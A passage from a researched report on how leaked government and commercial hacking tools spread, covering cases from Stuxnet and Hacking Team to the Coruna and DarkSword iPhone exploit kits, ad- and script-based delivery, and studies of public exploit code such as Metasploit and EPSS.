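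The tools probably didn't spread mainly because the thieves, as far as anyone knows, never published them, so nobody else had the chance to use them. The countermeasures were sensible but probably mattered less. The US government later identified the thieves as the Russian intelligence service behind the SolarWinds intrusion. Hackers that skilled had little reason to switch to FireEye's tools, and the company did not expect the theft to improve their capabilities much.

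The leak of OilRig's tools is a better test, because anyone could get them. OilRig is an espionage group that American officials link to Iran. In March 2019 somebody began posting its files and the names of alleged members on hacking forums and Twitter, and later in a Telegram channel. In *Behind the Scenes with OilRig*, Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged the tools consistent with those it had tracked for years.

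The leak included two backdoors, Glimpse and Poison Frog, with the server software for controlling them. Glimpse also came with a graphical control panel and a setup guide. The leak also contained scripts for redirecting a victim's internet traffic, with instructions, and several web shells, small programs that an intruder plants on a web server to control it remotely. The kit was fairly complete, although SecurityWeek reports that the leakers had apparently removed the relevant passwords.

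Two security specialists disagreed that spring about whether others would reuse the leaked tools. In CyberScoop's *How companies*, Brandon Levene of Chronicle, Alphabet's security company, points out that the leak contained no zero-days and predicts that the tools would not be easy to reuse. In Information Security Buzz's *Explained* (2019), Alexander Heid of SecurityScorecard expects criminals and amateurs around the world to pick up the scripts, though with less effect than the NSA's tools had. Levene's forecast has held up better, since no wave of attacks with the leaked tools followed. OilRig kept operating, and ESET lists a series of new backdoors that the group deployed between 2021 and 2023.

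The leak also contained nearly 13,000 stolen sets of credentials and links to more than 100 web shells at 87 organisations, which were more immediately useful than the tools. A criminal might have used them without learning how OilRig's backdoors worked, but they lost their value as victims changed passwords and cleaned their servers.

Symantec reported in June 2019 that Turla, a Russian group more capable than OilRig, had taken over some of OilRig's servers and used them to get its own malware onto a victim's network in January 2018, more than a year before the leak.

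### Triton

Triton is malware for industrial safety systems, the controllers that shut a plant down when pressure or temperature, for example, becomes dangerous. In 2017 attackers installed it on Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They could have used it to disable the plant's protection and then caused an explosion or a release of toxic gas. They seem to have triggered a shutdown by mistake, which led to the malware's discovery. That December the main files appeared on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, and copies soon reached the code-sharing site GitHub.

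All public reports of later activity concern the original group. FireEye said in 2019 that it had found the group at another industrial site. In 2022 American prosecutors unsealed charges against an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, who they said had also tried to break into an American company that managed similar facilities.

Triton's code covers only the end of a long operation. An attacker first has to get into the company's network, cross into the plant's control systems, reach the safety controllers and find them in a mode that accepts new programs. The attacker must also understand the plant well enough to choose a harmful change. The code was written for certain versions of one manufacturer's controllers.

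Criminals can get money from an industrial company more easily by infecting its business computers with ransomware than by attacking its safety systems. In 2021, ransomware hit Colonial Pipeline's business computers, and the company shut down its fuel pipeline and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

### Stuxnet's exploit and its payload

Stuxnet, the worm that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, is a clearer comparison because it contained one tool that spread widely and another that nobody reused. The worm spread beyond its intended targets and infected about 100,000 computers, most of them unconnected with Iran's enrichment programme, according to Packet Storm's *Windows Bug Used To Spread Stuxnet Worlds Most Exploited*. Every infected machine had a copy, so other attackers could study the worm without a leak from its developers.

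One of Stuxnet's zero-days was a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. Just opening a folder that contained a malicious shortcut, for instance on a USB stick, could make Windows run the attacker's code. The Equation Group had exploited this flaw since 2008, two years before researchers discovered Stuxnet. Later users included the operators of Gauss, a state-sponsored spying program in the Middle East, and Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments.

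Many other malware developers also exploited the flaw. Microsoft issued a patch in August 2010 but did not fix the last of the vulnerable code until March 2015. Even so, SecurityWeek reports that Microsoft ranked the flaw as the most commonly targeted vulnerability of 2015.

Kaspersky's *The 0-day Vulnerability exploited by Stuxnet still threatens users* (2014) reports that 19 million users encountered an exploit for the flaw in the eight months to June 2014. Nearly two thirds of the detections came from computers running Windows XP. In 2016, about 1.07 million users still encountered the exploit, or 24.68 per cent of those who encountered any exploit.

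These numbers overstate how many attacks took place. A worm on a neglected server can keep creating malicious shortcuts in a shared folder, and Kaspersky's software records a detection each time a protected user clicks one. The company warns that it cannot separate these cases from real attacks.

The part of Stuxnet that attacked the centrifuges has no other known use. It looked for particular Siemens controllers connected to motor drives from two manufacturers, with the drives running at speeds typical of enrichment, and left other equipment alone. Within months, Symantec and others had publicly explained how it worked. A good engineer could have learned from it, but attacking any other plant would have required a new payload, and criminals had no obvious way to make money from such an attack. The shortcut exploit, by contrast, could deliver any program to any Windows computer with the flaw.

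### Hacking Team's exploits and its spyware

Hacking Team's internal files leaked in 2015. *The Italian Connection* (Moran and Koehl, 2015) dates the leak to 5 July, when an unknown hacker announced the breach on Twitter and released the files. The archive of more than 400 gigabytes contained the company's surveillance suite and zero-days in Adobe Flash Player, which web browsers then used for video and animation.

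Criminals had the first Flash exploit within days. Patricia (2015), in *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits*, a post for the security firm F-Secure, lists six exploit kits that adopted it. Detections of Flash exploits rose from 6 July. Adobe released a patch on 8 July, and detections began to fall about two days later. SecurityWeek reports that criminals were using the kits to install Cryptowall ransomware, among other things.

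Researchers then found another Flash zero-day in the archive, and the exploit kits adopted that one too. Malwarebytes' *Another Hacking Team Flash Player 0day Uncovered* (2015) reports that it appeared in Angler on 11 July, Neutrino on 13 July, RIG on 14 July and Magnitude on 15 July.

The first exploit leaked as a demonstration that only opened the computer's calculator, along with a long explanatory file, according to a news story on Vulners, a vulnerability database. Malwarebytes, quoted by Security Affairs, thought these instructions might explain why the exploit's adoption was one of the fastest on record. According to Kaspersky, the spy group Fancy Bear was using a rewritten version 24 hours after the leak.

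Criminals without such skills could rely on exploit kit developers. Once those few developers had adapted the exploit, their customers needed only malware to deliver and a way to bring visitors to an infected web page.

The surveillance suite, Remote Control System, was closer to a finished product, since the leak included ready-made installers as well as source code, and bloggers explained how to set it up. Yet the best-documented new user is the Callisto Group, an espionage outfit that Britain linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, in 2023. F-Secure's *Callisto Group* (2017) describes emails that the group sent in early 2016 to soldiers, officials, journalists and think-tank staff. The group used the leaked installers and apparently ignored the source code. Its emails used no exploit, so the spyware could run only if recipients clicked an icon in a document and, in recent versions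 of Word, dismissed a warning. F-Secure knew of no successful infection, and most antivirus products could already block the spyware.

Other samples of the suite turned up after the leak, but ESET tied them to Hacking Team's own developers. Security Affairs reports that these samples continued the company's version numbering, and that ESET identified Callisto's samples as the case of code reuse.

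The archive also contained VectorEDK, an implant for firmware, the software that starts a computer before Windows loads. An implant there survives if the owner reinstalls Windows or replaces the hard drive. Kaspersky's *MosaicRegressor* reports a lightly modified version on two victims' machines in 2019. It was part of a larger espionage campaign against diplomats and non-profit workers with ties to North Korea. Kaspersky could not determine how the attackers had installed it. Hacking Team's own method was to start the target computer from a prepared USB stick, which would not work for mass infection.

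A skilled group may not choose leaked code even when it is available. ESET's *LoJax* describes the first firmware implant of this kind that researchers caught in real use, in 2018. The Hacking Team and Vault 7 leaks had both revealed firmware implants by then, but Fancy Bear, the group behind this one, had instead adapted a commercial anti-theft program.

### Which explanations fit the cases

The table compares the tools on the conditions that might explain their spread, with EternalBlue at the top for reference.

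| Tool | Targets within reach | Patch when exposed | Work and skill still needed | Way to make money | Warning to defenders | Reuse found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Very many | Yes, for a month | Little | Mining, ransomware | Patch and alerts | Very wide |
| Stuxnet's shortcut exploit | Very many | No | Little | Any criminal malware | Public reports, then a patch | Very wide |
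| Hacking Team's Flash exploits | Very many | No | Some, with instructions | Any criminal malware | Public reports, patches within days | Criminal kits and spies |
| Shadow Brokers' firewall exploits | Few without prior access | Not for EXTRABACON | Access and a password | Indirect | Maker's advisories | Little, and uncertain |
| FireEye's test tools | Unpatched systems | Yes | Little for the thieves | Indirect | Over 300 countermeasures | None reported |
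| DanderSpritz | Machines already compromised | Not applicable | Considerable training | Indirect | Public analysis | No wide criminal use known |
| Hive | Machines already compromised | Not applicable | Adapting source code | Indirect | Source code public | One sample |
| OilRig's tools | Machines already compromised | Not applicable | Some setup | Indirect | Detailed public analysis | No wave of reuse |
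| Hacking Team's spyware | Anyone who could be tricked | Not applicable | Little | Indirect | Antivirus detection | One group |
| Hacking Team's firmware implant | Probably needed physical access | Not applicable | Adaptation to the machine | None obvious | Few products could detect it | Two victims |
| Stuxnet's payload | A few plants | Not applicable | A new payload for each plant | None obvious | Detailed public analysis | None known |
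| Triton | Certain safety controllers | No | Very great | Easier alternatives | Government and company alerts | Original group only |

Whether a flaw had been patched is a poor predictor of which tools spread. EternalBlue spread after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used, and EXTRABACON had little visible effect even though Cisco had not fixed its flaw. Patches matter more for how long an exploit stays in use, but only if people install them. Use of the Flash exploit began to fall two days after Adobe's patch, while the shortcut exploit was still common six years after Microsoft's.

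Warnings also don't explain much about why these tools didn't spread, because defenders received one in nearly every case. FireEye's warning was the most thorough, but only the thieves had obtained the tools it covered.

A leaked tool is more likely to spread if it is ready to use, but that isn't enough on its own. Anyone could install Hacking Team's spyware, yet hardly anyone is known to have done so. The unfinished Flash exploit spread much faster because a few skilled developers had a business reason to finish it for everyone else.

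The three exploits that spread widely all let attackers break into large numbers of ordinary computers without prior access. They could also deliver whatever malware a criminal already used, so the criminal needed no new way of making money. Most of the other tools were useful only after a break-in or against very few targets. FireEye's exploits are the main exception, but attackers already had other exploits for the same flaws.

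Whether a leaked tool spread also depended on whether criminals already had something nearly as good. They could buy or download plenty of remote-control programs, so a government's version added little, even if it was better made. DoublePulsar was also an implant, but it spread widely because it came with the exploit EternalBlue. An implant or framework could still spread without an exploit if it were clearly better than what criminals had and easy to run.

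A dozen tools can suggest what helps a leak spread, but we can't use them to estimate what share of leaked tools will spread, because the sample is small and most of the tools were famous enough to attract researchers.

### Reuse that nobody detects

An entry such as "none known" is reliable only if somebody has looked. VectorEDK's source code was public for about four years before the two known infections in 2019, and Kaspersky found those only with a firmware scanner it had added to its products that year. When 360 Netlab caught xdr33, no antivirus engine on VirusTotal flagged the file, although the code it was based on had been public since 2017. There may be undetected copies of both.

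The difficulty of attribution adds to the uncertainty. Kaspersky suggests that people who reuse leaked code are less likely to be exposed. An investigator who finds such code may blame its original owner, or may mistake the owner's continued work for reuse by someone else. The second mistake could easily have happened with Hacking Team's later samples.

Mass criminal use is much harder to miss than a spying operation with two victims, which can go unnoticed for years. Ransomware victims find out as soon as their files are locked, and internet scans quickly detected DoublePulsar. If gangs had adopted DanderSpritz or Hive on a similar scale, the firms that investigate break-ins would have found them repeatedly. The public record is therefore fairly good evidence that these tools did not spread among ordinary criminals, but weak evidence that other governments did not use them.

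## Coruna and DarkSword: government-grade iPhone exploits in criminal hands

An attacker must exploit several flaws together to take over an iPhone through a web page. Apple keeps the browser in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the system with few privileges, so an attacker who gets code running there still has to break out and take control of the kernel before reading the owner's messages and passwords. A few companies developed kits that did all of this and sold them to governments, so for years the known victims were mostly journalists, dissidents and officials. In 2025 and 2026 two such kits, Coruna and DarkSword, reached criminals, who used them to steal cryptocurrency from ordinary people.

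### Coruna's first three known users

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (3 March 2026) is the main source on the older kit. Coruna contains 23 exploits in five complete chains, which together cover iPhones running iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). A script on the web page that delivers the kit checks the visitor's iPhone model and iOS version and loads the exploits that fit. It stops if the visitor is browsing privately or has turned on Lockdown Mode, an optional Apple setting for people who expect to be spied on.

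Google's analysts first captured part of an iPhone exploit chain in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it against selected people. They name neither the company nor the customer. That summer they found the same exploit framework on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of online shops and local services. A suspected Russian espionage group, which Google calls UNC6353, was sending the exploits only to selected iPhone users in one area.

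At the end of the year, the kit appeared on a very large number of fake Chinese websites, mostly about finance. One imitated a cryptocurrency exchange and urged visitors to open it on an iPhone. The sites attacked any vulnerable iPhone that visited them, wherever its owner was. Google attributes them to UNC6691, a financially motivated group that operates from China.

The exploits were the same each time, but the criminals' payload was built for theft. It searched the phone's pictures for QR codes and its notes for cryptocurrency recovery phrases, sequences of words that give anyone who has them control of a wallet. Other modules targeted 18 wallet apps. Google remarks that a surveillance company's payload would normally do other things, but it does not describe what the first two users installed, so the change from spying to stealing is a safe inference from who those users were.

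UNC6691 therefore had to supply the fake websites and a way to make money from infected phones. The payload's log messages are in Chinese, and Google suspects that an AI language model wrote some of its comments. The exploits, by contrast, came with extensive documentation in native English. At least once, the group mistakenly put the kit's debug version online, where a rival gang could have copied the exposed exploits. That version also showed the exploits' internal names, and Google learned from it that the developers probably called the kit Coruna.

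All of these attackers were using n-days. Coruna's newest browser exploit relied on a flaw that Apple had fixed in iOS 17.3, on 22 January 2024. A few later-stage exploits worked on slightly newer versions, but attackers couldn't use them without a working browser exploit. The surveillance customer was about 13 months behind the patch when Google first saw the kit, and the criminals were nearly two years behind it. But many phones were still vulnerable. Smalley (2026), in *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware*, reports cryptocurrency thefts from more than 42,000 devices through the fake finance sites, but doesn't explain where the number comes from.

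An exploit this old is worth far more to thieves than to a government, because thieves rarely need one particular victim. A second-hand trade between the two makes economic sense, and Google thinks one is already active.

### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking tools for the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole eight exploit components and sold them for cryptocurrency to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that buys and resells exploits. He pleaded guilty, and in February 2026 a US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

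It is less certain whether Coruna was among the stolen goods. In March 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group said it was "unclear" how the kit had passed from user to user, and did not mention Williams. In November, Smalley wrote that Coruna had been stolen from a defence contractor and was "directly tied" to what Williams did, but the article gives no evidence for that tie.

The circumstances are consistent with this account. Williams sold to a Russian broker, the second known user of Coruna was probably Russian, and the developers wrote good English. Two of Coruna's exploits use flaws that were also exploited as zero-days in Operation Triangulation, an elaborate iPhone spying campaign that Kaspersky discovered in 2023. This overlap places Coruna among sophisticated tools, but it is weak evidence that the same developers made both, because others could study the flaws once Apple had fixed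 them.

A sale to Operation Zero does not explain how the first known user, a surveillance company's customer, got the kit, or how it later got from suspected Russian spies to thieves in China. Comparing the eight stolen components with Coruna's 23 exploits doesn't show whether they match, since a component might be part of an exploit or a bundle of several. Williams's theft is proven, and some of Coruna plausibly came from it, but nobody has publicly documented how the kit then reached its known users.

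### DarkSword's customers

On 18 March, two weeks after its report on Coruna, Google described a second kit, DarkSword. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026), the kit uses six flaws to take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Attackers had exploited three of them as zero-days. Google reported the flaws to Apple in late 2025, and Apple fixed the last of them in iOS 26.3, in February 2026.

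| First seen | Kit | User | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Coruna | Customer of an unnamed surveillance company | Selected people |
| Summer 2025 | Coruna | UNC6353, suspected Russian spies | Selected visitors to Ukrainian websites |
| Early November 2025 | DarkSword | UNC6748, not publicly identified | People in Saudi Arabia, through a fake Snapchat site |
| Late November 2025 | DarkSword | Turkish surveillance company PARS Defense | People in Turkey |
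| December 2025 | DarkSword | UNC6353 again | Visitors to Ukrainian websites |
| End of 2025 | Coruna | UNC6691, a profit-seeking group in China | Anyone with a vulnerable iPhone |
| January 2026 | DarkSword | Another PARS Defense customer | People in Malaysia |

These are the dates of the first sightings, and Google thinks other surveillance companies or attackers were probably using DarkSword too.

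Some of the buyers did not fully understand what they had bought. UNC6748 received new exploits during November, but the script that was supposed to choose between them sent the same one to every phone, whatever its iOS version. A Russian comment in UNC6353's code suggests that the group did not know whether a certain setting was still necessary. PARS Defense was more careful. It encrypted the exploits in transit, and its script chose correctly. Google concludes that all three adapted the same base code from DarkSword's developers. UNC6748 and UNC6353 therefore relied on other people's skill, at least for attacking iPhones, even though one of them was probably working for a state.

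DarkSword was also easier than Coruna to turn into a criminal tool. Its developers wrote every stage in JavaScript, the language of web pages, which servers send as text, so anyone who obtained the files could read and edit them. Using JavaScript also meant the developers didn't have to defeat the iPhone's ban on unapproved compiled programs. Google found the exploits technically sophisticated, although the code for loading them was cruder than Coruna's.

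The payload that UNC6353 used could already steal money, because it copied cryptocurrency wallets along with messages, saved passwords, location history and health data. Google believes that DarkSword's developers wrote the payload. Lookout, a mobile security company that worked on the discovery, describes a "hit-and-run" tool that takes credentials and wallets within minutes and then erases its traces. *Mobile malware warning from Ukrainian researchers includes iPhone exploit kit* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian government says Russian hackers attack its soldiers' and officials' phones for money as well as for intelligence. It is not publicly known whether UNC6353 kept any of the cryptocurrency.

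### The leak on GitHub

Within a week of Google's report, someone put a newer version of DarkSword on GitHub (Pogorelec, 2026, *An Instagram ad was all it took*). The upload was an accident, according to the headline of Antipov (2026), *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub, уже используют семь-восемь независимых групп*, which reports that seven or eight independent groups were using the leaked code by early August. Before the leak, Google had publicly identified three users, counting PARS Defense and its customers as one. These counts depend on how researchers group servers and code, so it is more certain that the number of users grew than by how much.

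The leak came about six weeks after the last patch, which gave defenders roughly the same head start they had with EternalBlue. Like EternalBlue and the Stuxnet shortcut exploit, DarkSword needed no prior access and could deliver any payload.

Some users have since improved DarkSword. In August 2026 the mobile security company iVerify examined a bank employee's infected iPhone and found a variant that it named P7. *Gefahr für iPhones* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) explains that P7 exploits no new flaws, but that its developers had greatly improved the malware DarkSword installs after taking over a phone. Criminal developers already knew how to do this sort of work.

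Capable state hackers also used DarkSword. The Hacker News' *APT29-Linked Hackers Hijack Web Analytics Script to Deliver iOS and Android Exploits* (2026) describes a campaign that the French security company Sekoia discovered in mid-October and attributes to APT29, the Russian group that investigators blame for the SolarWinds intrusion. The attackers hacked legitimate websites, set up imitations of others, and for a week in late summer controlled a script belonging to a Ukrainian web analytics service. Several sites that loaded the script dealt with the army, special forces or drones. The attackers delivered DarkSword to iPhones running iOS 18.5 and a different set of exploits to some Android phones.

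APT29 could probably have found or bought a better tool. But DarkSword was free, still worked on phones that people hadn't updated, and made its users harder to identify.

### Reaching victims through advertisements

A kit that works only on certain iOS versions will fail against many visitors to a hacked website. *Half-Click Attacks* (Parker, 2026), an iVerify article, explains that attackers can avoid this by buying ads, because ad platforms let buyers choose an audience by device, operating system version, location and interests. An attacker can, for example, pay to reach only people who have iOS 18.5 and an interest in cryptocurrency.

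iVerify recorded one such attack on Instagram. The infection started when the ad loaded, while the phone's owner was just scrolling. The same person later clicked a link and received a second DarkSword variant from somebody else. iVerify thinks both attackers were after cryptocurrency, and it saw no sign that the victim was an important target.

This delivery method may also have come from the surveillance industry. In October 2026 the Canadian research group Citizen Lab showed how the Israeli company Discover-Tech had bought ordinary advertising space and sent extra code to chosen phones, including at least 45 at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. iVerify believes that the technique has since passed to criminals. But criminals have spread malware through online ads for many years, so the two industries may equally have developed the idea independently.

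MoldyRoost is the largest documented operation of this kind. Roshan and Stein (2026), writing for the advertising security company Confiant in *MoldyRoost*, linked it to more than 480 advertising domains between 12 May and 17 November 2026 and found that it had targeted over 47 countries. Its operators buy ads in bulk. Tapping an ad opens a page that looks harmless to inspectors but attacks vulnerable iPhones as it loads. A separate script selects the exploit kit based on the phone's iOS version.

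Roshan and Stein conclude that MoldyRoost did not write the kits it uses. Its own contribution is commercial. In mid-November, one of its servers exposed its source code, which showed that the operators build a separate payload for each sales channel and credit every stolen wallet to the channel that brought in the victim. Legitimate companies work out which ads are profitable in the same way, and it requires no skill in breaking into phones.

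Other criminals sell the visitors. An operation called DeadTag re-registers expired domains that once belonged to analytics and advertising services. Many websites still load scripts from those domains, and the new owner can replace the scripts. After one such domain changed hands on 15 September 2026, online shops that had forgotten about the old script began redirecting some of their customers to traffic brokers, who sold them on to an investment scam, an online casino and a fake cryptocurrency trading site. The trading site delivered DarkSword with the P7 payload.

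Pogorelec reports that DeadTag's network covers more than 660 domains, and that the sites loading code from them receive an estimated 135 million visits a month. The researchers did not report how many phones were infected, and the traffic estimate is a poor guide to that number because one person can make many visits, most visitors do not have a vulnerable iPhone, and the brokers sent many visitors elsewhere.

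### The Optimizely attack

On 16 November 2026 an attacker delivered the kits through some of the world's best-known websites. Companies use Optimizely to test different versions of their web pages, and each customer's site loads a script from the service. The attacker exploited a flaw in the service to add malicious code to some of those scripts. The Hacker News' *Hijacked Optimizely Scripts Served Card Skimmer and iOS Exploit Kits* (2026) reports the findings of Report URI, a firm that monitors scripts on websites. The firm checked 1,611 Optimizely scripts and found the code in 188 of them, belonging to 178 organisations, including CNN, the BBC, Zoom and HSBC. The true number is probably higher, since the firm could check only the scripts it located in time.

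The first infected script appeared on the BBC's site at 04:21 UTC. A general clean-up began at about 20:40, so some pages may have carried the code for more than 16 hours. The code replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's own and recorded card details. On iPhones and iPads, it was also set up to load a further stage, which Roshan and Stein identify as Coruna and DarkSword. They consider the attack separate from MoldyRoost, although parts of MoldyRoost use a script from the same family as the one that matched each phone to a kit in this attack.

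An attacker who could already place code on the websites of CNN and HSBC added two formerly secret iPhone exploit kits to an ordinary card-stealing operation. The attack is good evidence of how widely the exploits could be served to visitors and how routine the kits had become. Report URI did not confirm that any iPhone was taken over, so how many phones the exploits worked on is unknown.

### How many phones

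iVerify's annual report, published on 10 November 2026, gives the best available estimate of infections. About 75 per cent of the company's detections that year involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword, and the rest involved commercial spyware such as NSO Group's Pegasus. It found 1.07 infections per 1,000 scans by consumers, who can check their phones for free, and 0.7 per 1,000 at businesses. iVerify attributes the lower business rate to enforced updates and other protections.

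Its co-founder Rocky Cole would not give Smalley an exact number of consumer devices, but said it was in the hundreds of thousands. If most were scanned once, the consumer rate is based on roughly 100 to 1,000 infections. That is enough to show that the problem is real, but it is a small sample for estimates about particular countries or types of user.

The sample was also self-selected. People who check their phones are more likely than others to suspect something, which pushes the rate up, but many scans will miss a tool that erases its traces within minutes. Nobody can say which error is larger, so multiplying the rate by the number of iPhones in the world would be a mistake. iVerify also sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in people worrying about them.

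Comparisons over time are hard for the same reason. In December 2024 the company reported Pegasus on 2.5 of every 1,000 devices, more than twice the total rate for 2026. If a quarter of the 2026 consumer infections were commercial spyware, its rate would have fallen to about 0.27 per 1,000, roughly a ninth of the earlier figure. Most of this drop must come from a change in who was scanned, because many of the earlier users had reason to fear a government and the number of ordinary consumers has since quadrupled.

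Cole told Smalley that his researchers had expected the infection rate to fall as these lower-risk users joined, but it stayed roughly level in 2026, according to *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026). The obvious explanation is that many ordinary users now have infected phones too, as one would expect from the MoldyRoost and DeadTag campaigns. The shift in who was attacking is therefore iVerify's firmest finding.

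Apple warns people it believes spyware operators have targeted, but victims of Coruna and DarkSword seldom receive these warnings. iVerify saw no infected phone whose owner had received one, and suggests that Apple concentrates on states and well-known spyware companies.

App makers have begun warning iPhone users themselves. In late November Telegram's chief executive wrote that attackers were hacking iPhones "on a massive scale", and on 30 November WhatsApp said it would require everyone with a vulnerable iOS version to update over the coming weeks. Neither company named the exploits or said how many victims there were. The Hacker News' *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) infers that they were probably referring to kits like Coruna and DarkSword. Forcing updates would be an unusual step for WhatsApp to take over a minor problem, since it risks locking out users whom advertisers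 pay to reach.

### SilkPath and GhostWave

Coruna works only up to iOS 17.2.1, and DarkSword starts at 18.4. MoldyRoost's exposed source code suggests that somebody has tried to fill this gap and to attack phones that DarkSword can't. Its selection script assigns every iOS version from 13.0 to 26 to one of four kits: Coruna, DarkSword, and two called SilkPath and GhostWave. SilkPath "fills post-Coruna gap", according to a comment in the code. GhostWave is for phones patched against DarkSword, including those running an up-to-date iOS 18, and has a separate stage for iOS 26.3.

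If both kits worked, criminals could attack many people who had followed the usual advice. But the exposed code lacks the files that would prove they worked. Roshan and Stein found neither SilkPath's loader nor GhostWave's stage for iOS 26.3. The GhostWave code they did find reuses DarkSword's loader and requests the exploit from the server. The missing files may be on another server, or the operators may have expected to receive them but never did.

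A selection script that targets an iOS version is poor evidence that the exploit works on it. DeadTag's fake trading site launched DarkSword on phones up to iOS 18.7.2, although, according to Google, Apple had fixed both kernel flaws in that version. EconoTimes' *Code Analysis Finds DarkSword-PROV2 Paths in Two iOS Ranges* (2026) reports a similar exaggeration in another variant, which its makers advertise for iOS 13 onwards. An analysis of the code found usable routes only in iOS 18.6 to 18.7.2 and 26.0 to 26.1. The flaws that DarkSword uses on later versions of iOS 18 were still open in iOS 26.0, so covering that version would not have required a new discovery. Support for iOS 26.1 is harder to explain, because Apple had fixed the kernel flaws by then. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and gives few details, so its report needs confirmation.

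Nobody has publicly identified who wrote SilkPath or GhostWave. Roshan and Stein say only that MoldyRoost's kits come from the Coruna and DarkSword families. The original developers may have kept working and found new customers, or someone else may have taken the leaked code and replaced the exploits that no longer worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group had warned in March that several attackers now had advanced techniques they could combine with newly found flaws. An attacker who already has a working way past the iPhone's later defences has less of the attack left to develop.

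Of the two new kits, the one for iOS 26.3 would be harder to make. For the versions between Coruna and DarkSword, a developer could study flaws that Apple had already fixed and described. GhostWave's stage for iOS 26.3 would have to replace every exploit in DarkSword, because that release closed the last of the six flaws. It still might not need a zero-day, because iOS 26.3 was nine months old when Roshan and Stein found the code, and Apple had issued later updates. But an exploit for a fully updated iPhone would show that somebody supplying these criminals could make or buy new exploits. So far no researcher has published one from a criminal campaign.

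## Metasploit and the public release of exploit code

The iPhone kits changed hands in secret before one of them leaked, but far more exploit code is published deliberately than leaked. Security researchers post code to prove that a flaw is real, and professional testers share the tools they use to break into their clients' networks, so criminals can download both.

### How Metasploit divided up an attack

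The American researcher HD Moore released the first version of Metasploit in 2003, with 11 exploits. At the time, most published exploits were separate scripts. The author of each script had decided what it would do after breaking in, and often which version of Windows it would work on, so anyone who wanted something else had to rewrite part of it.

Metasploit split an attack into modules with a common interface. An exploit module gets code running on the target, and a payload module supplies that code, which might open a command line for the attacker. The user picks an exploit and a payload, without having to write either, and enters the target's address. The framework then joins the two and delivers them. Twenty exploits and ten compatible payloads can be combined into 200 different attacks, and a twenty-first exploit works with all ten payloads as soon as somebody adds it. Metasploit,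 which was free, gave its users much the same convenience that FuzzBunch gave NSA operators.

The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and kept the main framework free. Metasploit's collection of exploits is fairly small. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) reports that 24,133 flaws had public exploit code at the end of 2022, about one in eight of those in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue. Metasploit had modules for 1,905. It gained 94 entries during 2022, while people published 1,591 exploits on GitHub. But many scripts on GitHub are rough demonstrations that a novice couldn't repair, so a Metasploit module probably helps unskilled attackers more. RAND judged that amateurs had a fair chance of exploiting flaws that already have a patch, presumably in part because other people publish working code for those flaws.

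### Attacks before and after publication

Attacks often multiply once a flaw becomes public. For *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched Symantec's records from 11 million computers for attacks between 2008 and 2011. The records included every program that participating customers had downloaded, so once analysts had linked a malicious file to a flaw, the researchers could check whether any of these customers had downloaded the file before the flaw was disclosed.

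They found 18 such zero-days, including the shortcut flaw that Stuxnet exploited. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws had hit fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by a factor of up to 100,000.

That is the largest increase they saw, not a typical one. Part of it may come from criminals repackaging the same exploit in many files, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains most of it. More importantly, they measured the effect of disclosing a flaw. Disclosure can bring publicity, a patch and exploit code within days of each other, so their result can't separate the effect of the code from the effects of the publicity and the patch.

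A series of studies by the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, comes closer to doing so. Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the studies and supplied much of the data. *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* reports that flaws with public exploit code were seven times as likely to be exploited as those without it, and that detections rose fivefold after the code's release.

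Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) covers nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Its figures imply that about 20 per cent of the flaws with public exploit code had recorded exploitation, almost eight times the 2.6 per cent for other flaws. Among the exploited flaws, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity as the rest, at six times as many organisations. However, about two thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

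*Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 6* (2020), from the same series by Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security, follows 473 exploited flaws from 2019. Attackers normally had the advantage over defenders for about nine of the 15 months studied, but for 12 when exploit code came out before the patch. In those cases, exploitation also came an average of 47 days earlier. The 2021 study, which had more data, raised that figure to 98 days.

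Cyentia Institute and Kenna Security found that organisations took longer to fix flaws when exploit code came out before the patch, an average of 63 days against 53 for other flaws. Security companies also took longer to produce signatures for these flaws, the patterns their products use to recognise an attack. The differences are modest, but they do not support the argument, made by some researchers, that early release makes people fix flaws sooner.

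Defenders already use public exploit code to predict attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a free service that estimates the probability that attackers will use each published flaw within the next 30 days. According to Jacobs and colleagues, three of the 1,477 variables in version 3 record whether exploit code for a flaw is available in Metasploit, on GitHub or in Exploit-DB, a public archive. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, a company that fixed every flaw with a severity score of 7 or more would have to fix 50.7 per cent of all flaws. If it followed EPSS instead, it could cover about as many of the exploited flaws by fixing 6 per cent of all flaws.

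Version 5, the latest, came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633, up from 0.514 for version 4, on a scale where perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing about 0.025. It lists a better classifier for published exploit code among the improvements, so public code still feeds into the forecast, but it does not give the weight of each variable.

### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

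Published exploit code can predict attacks without causing them. Researchers prefer to write exploits for flaws that affect popular software and give an attacker full control, and attackers want the same flaws. Attackers would have heavily exploited many of them even if nobody had published any code.

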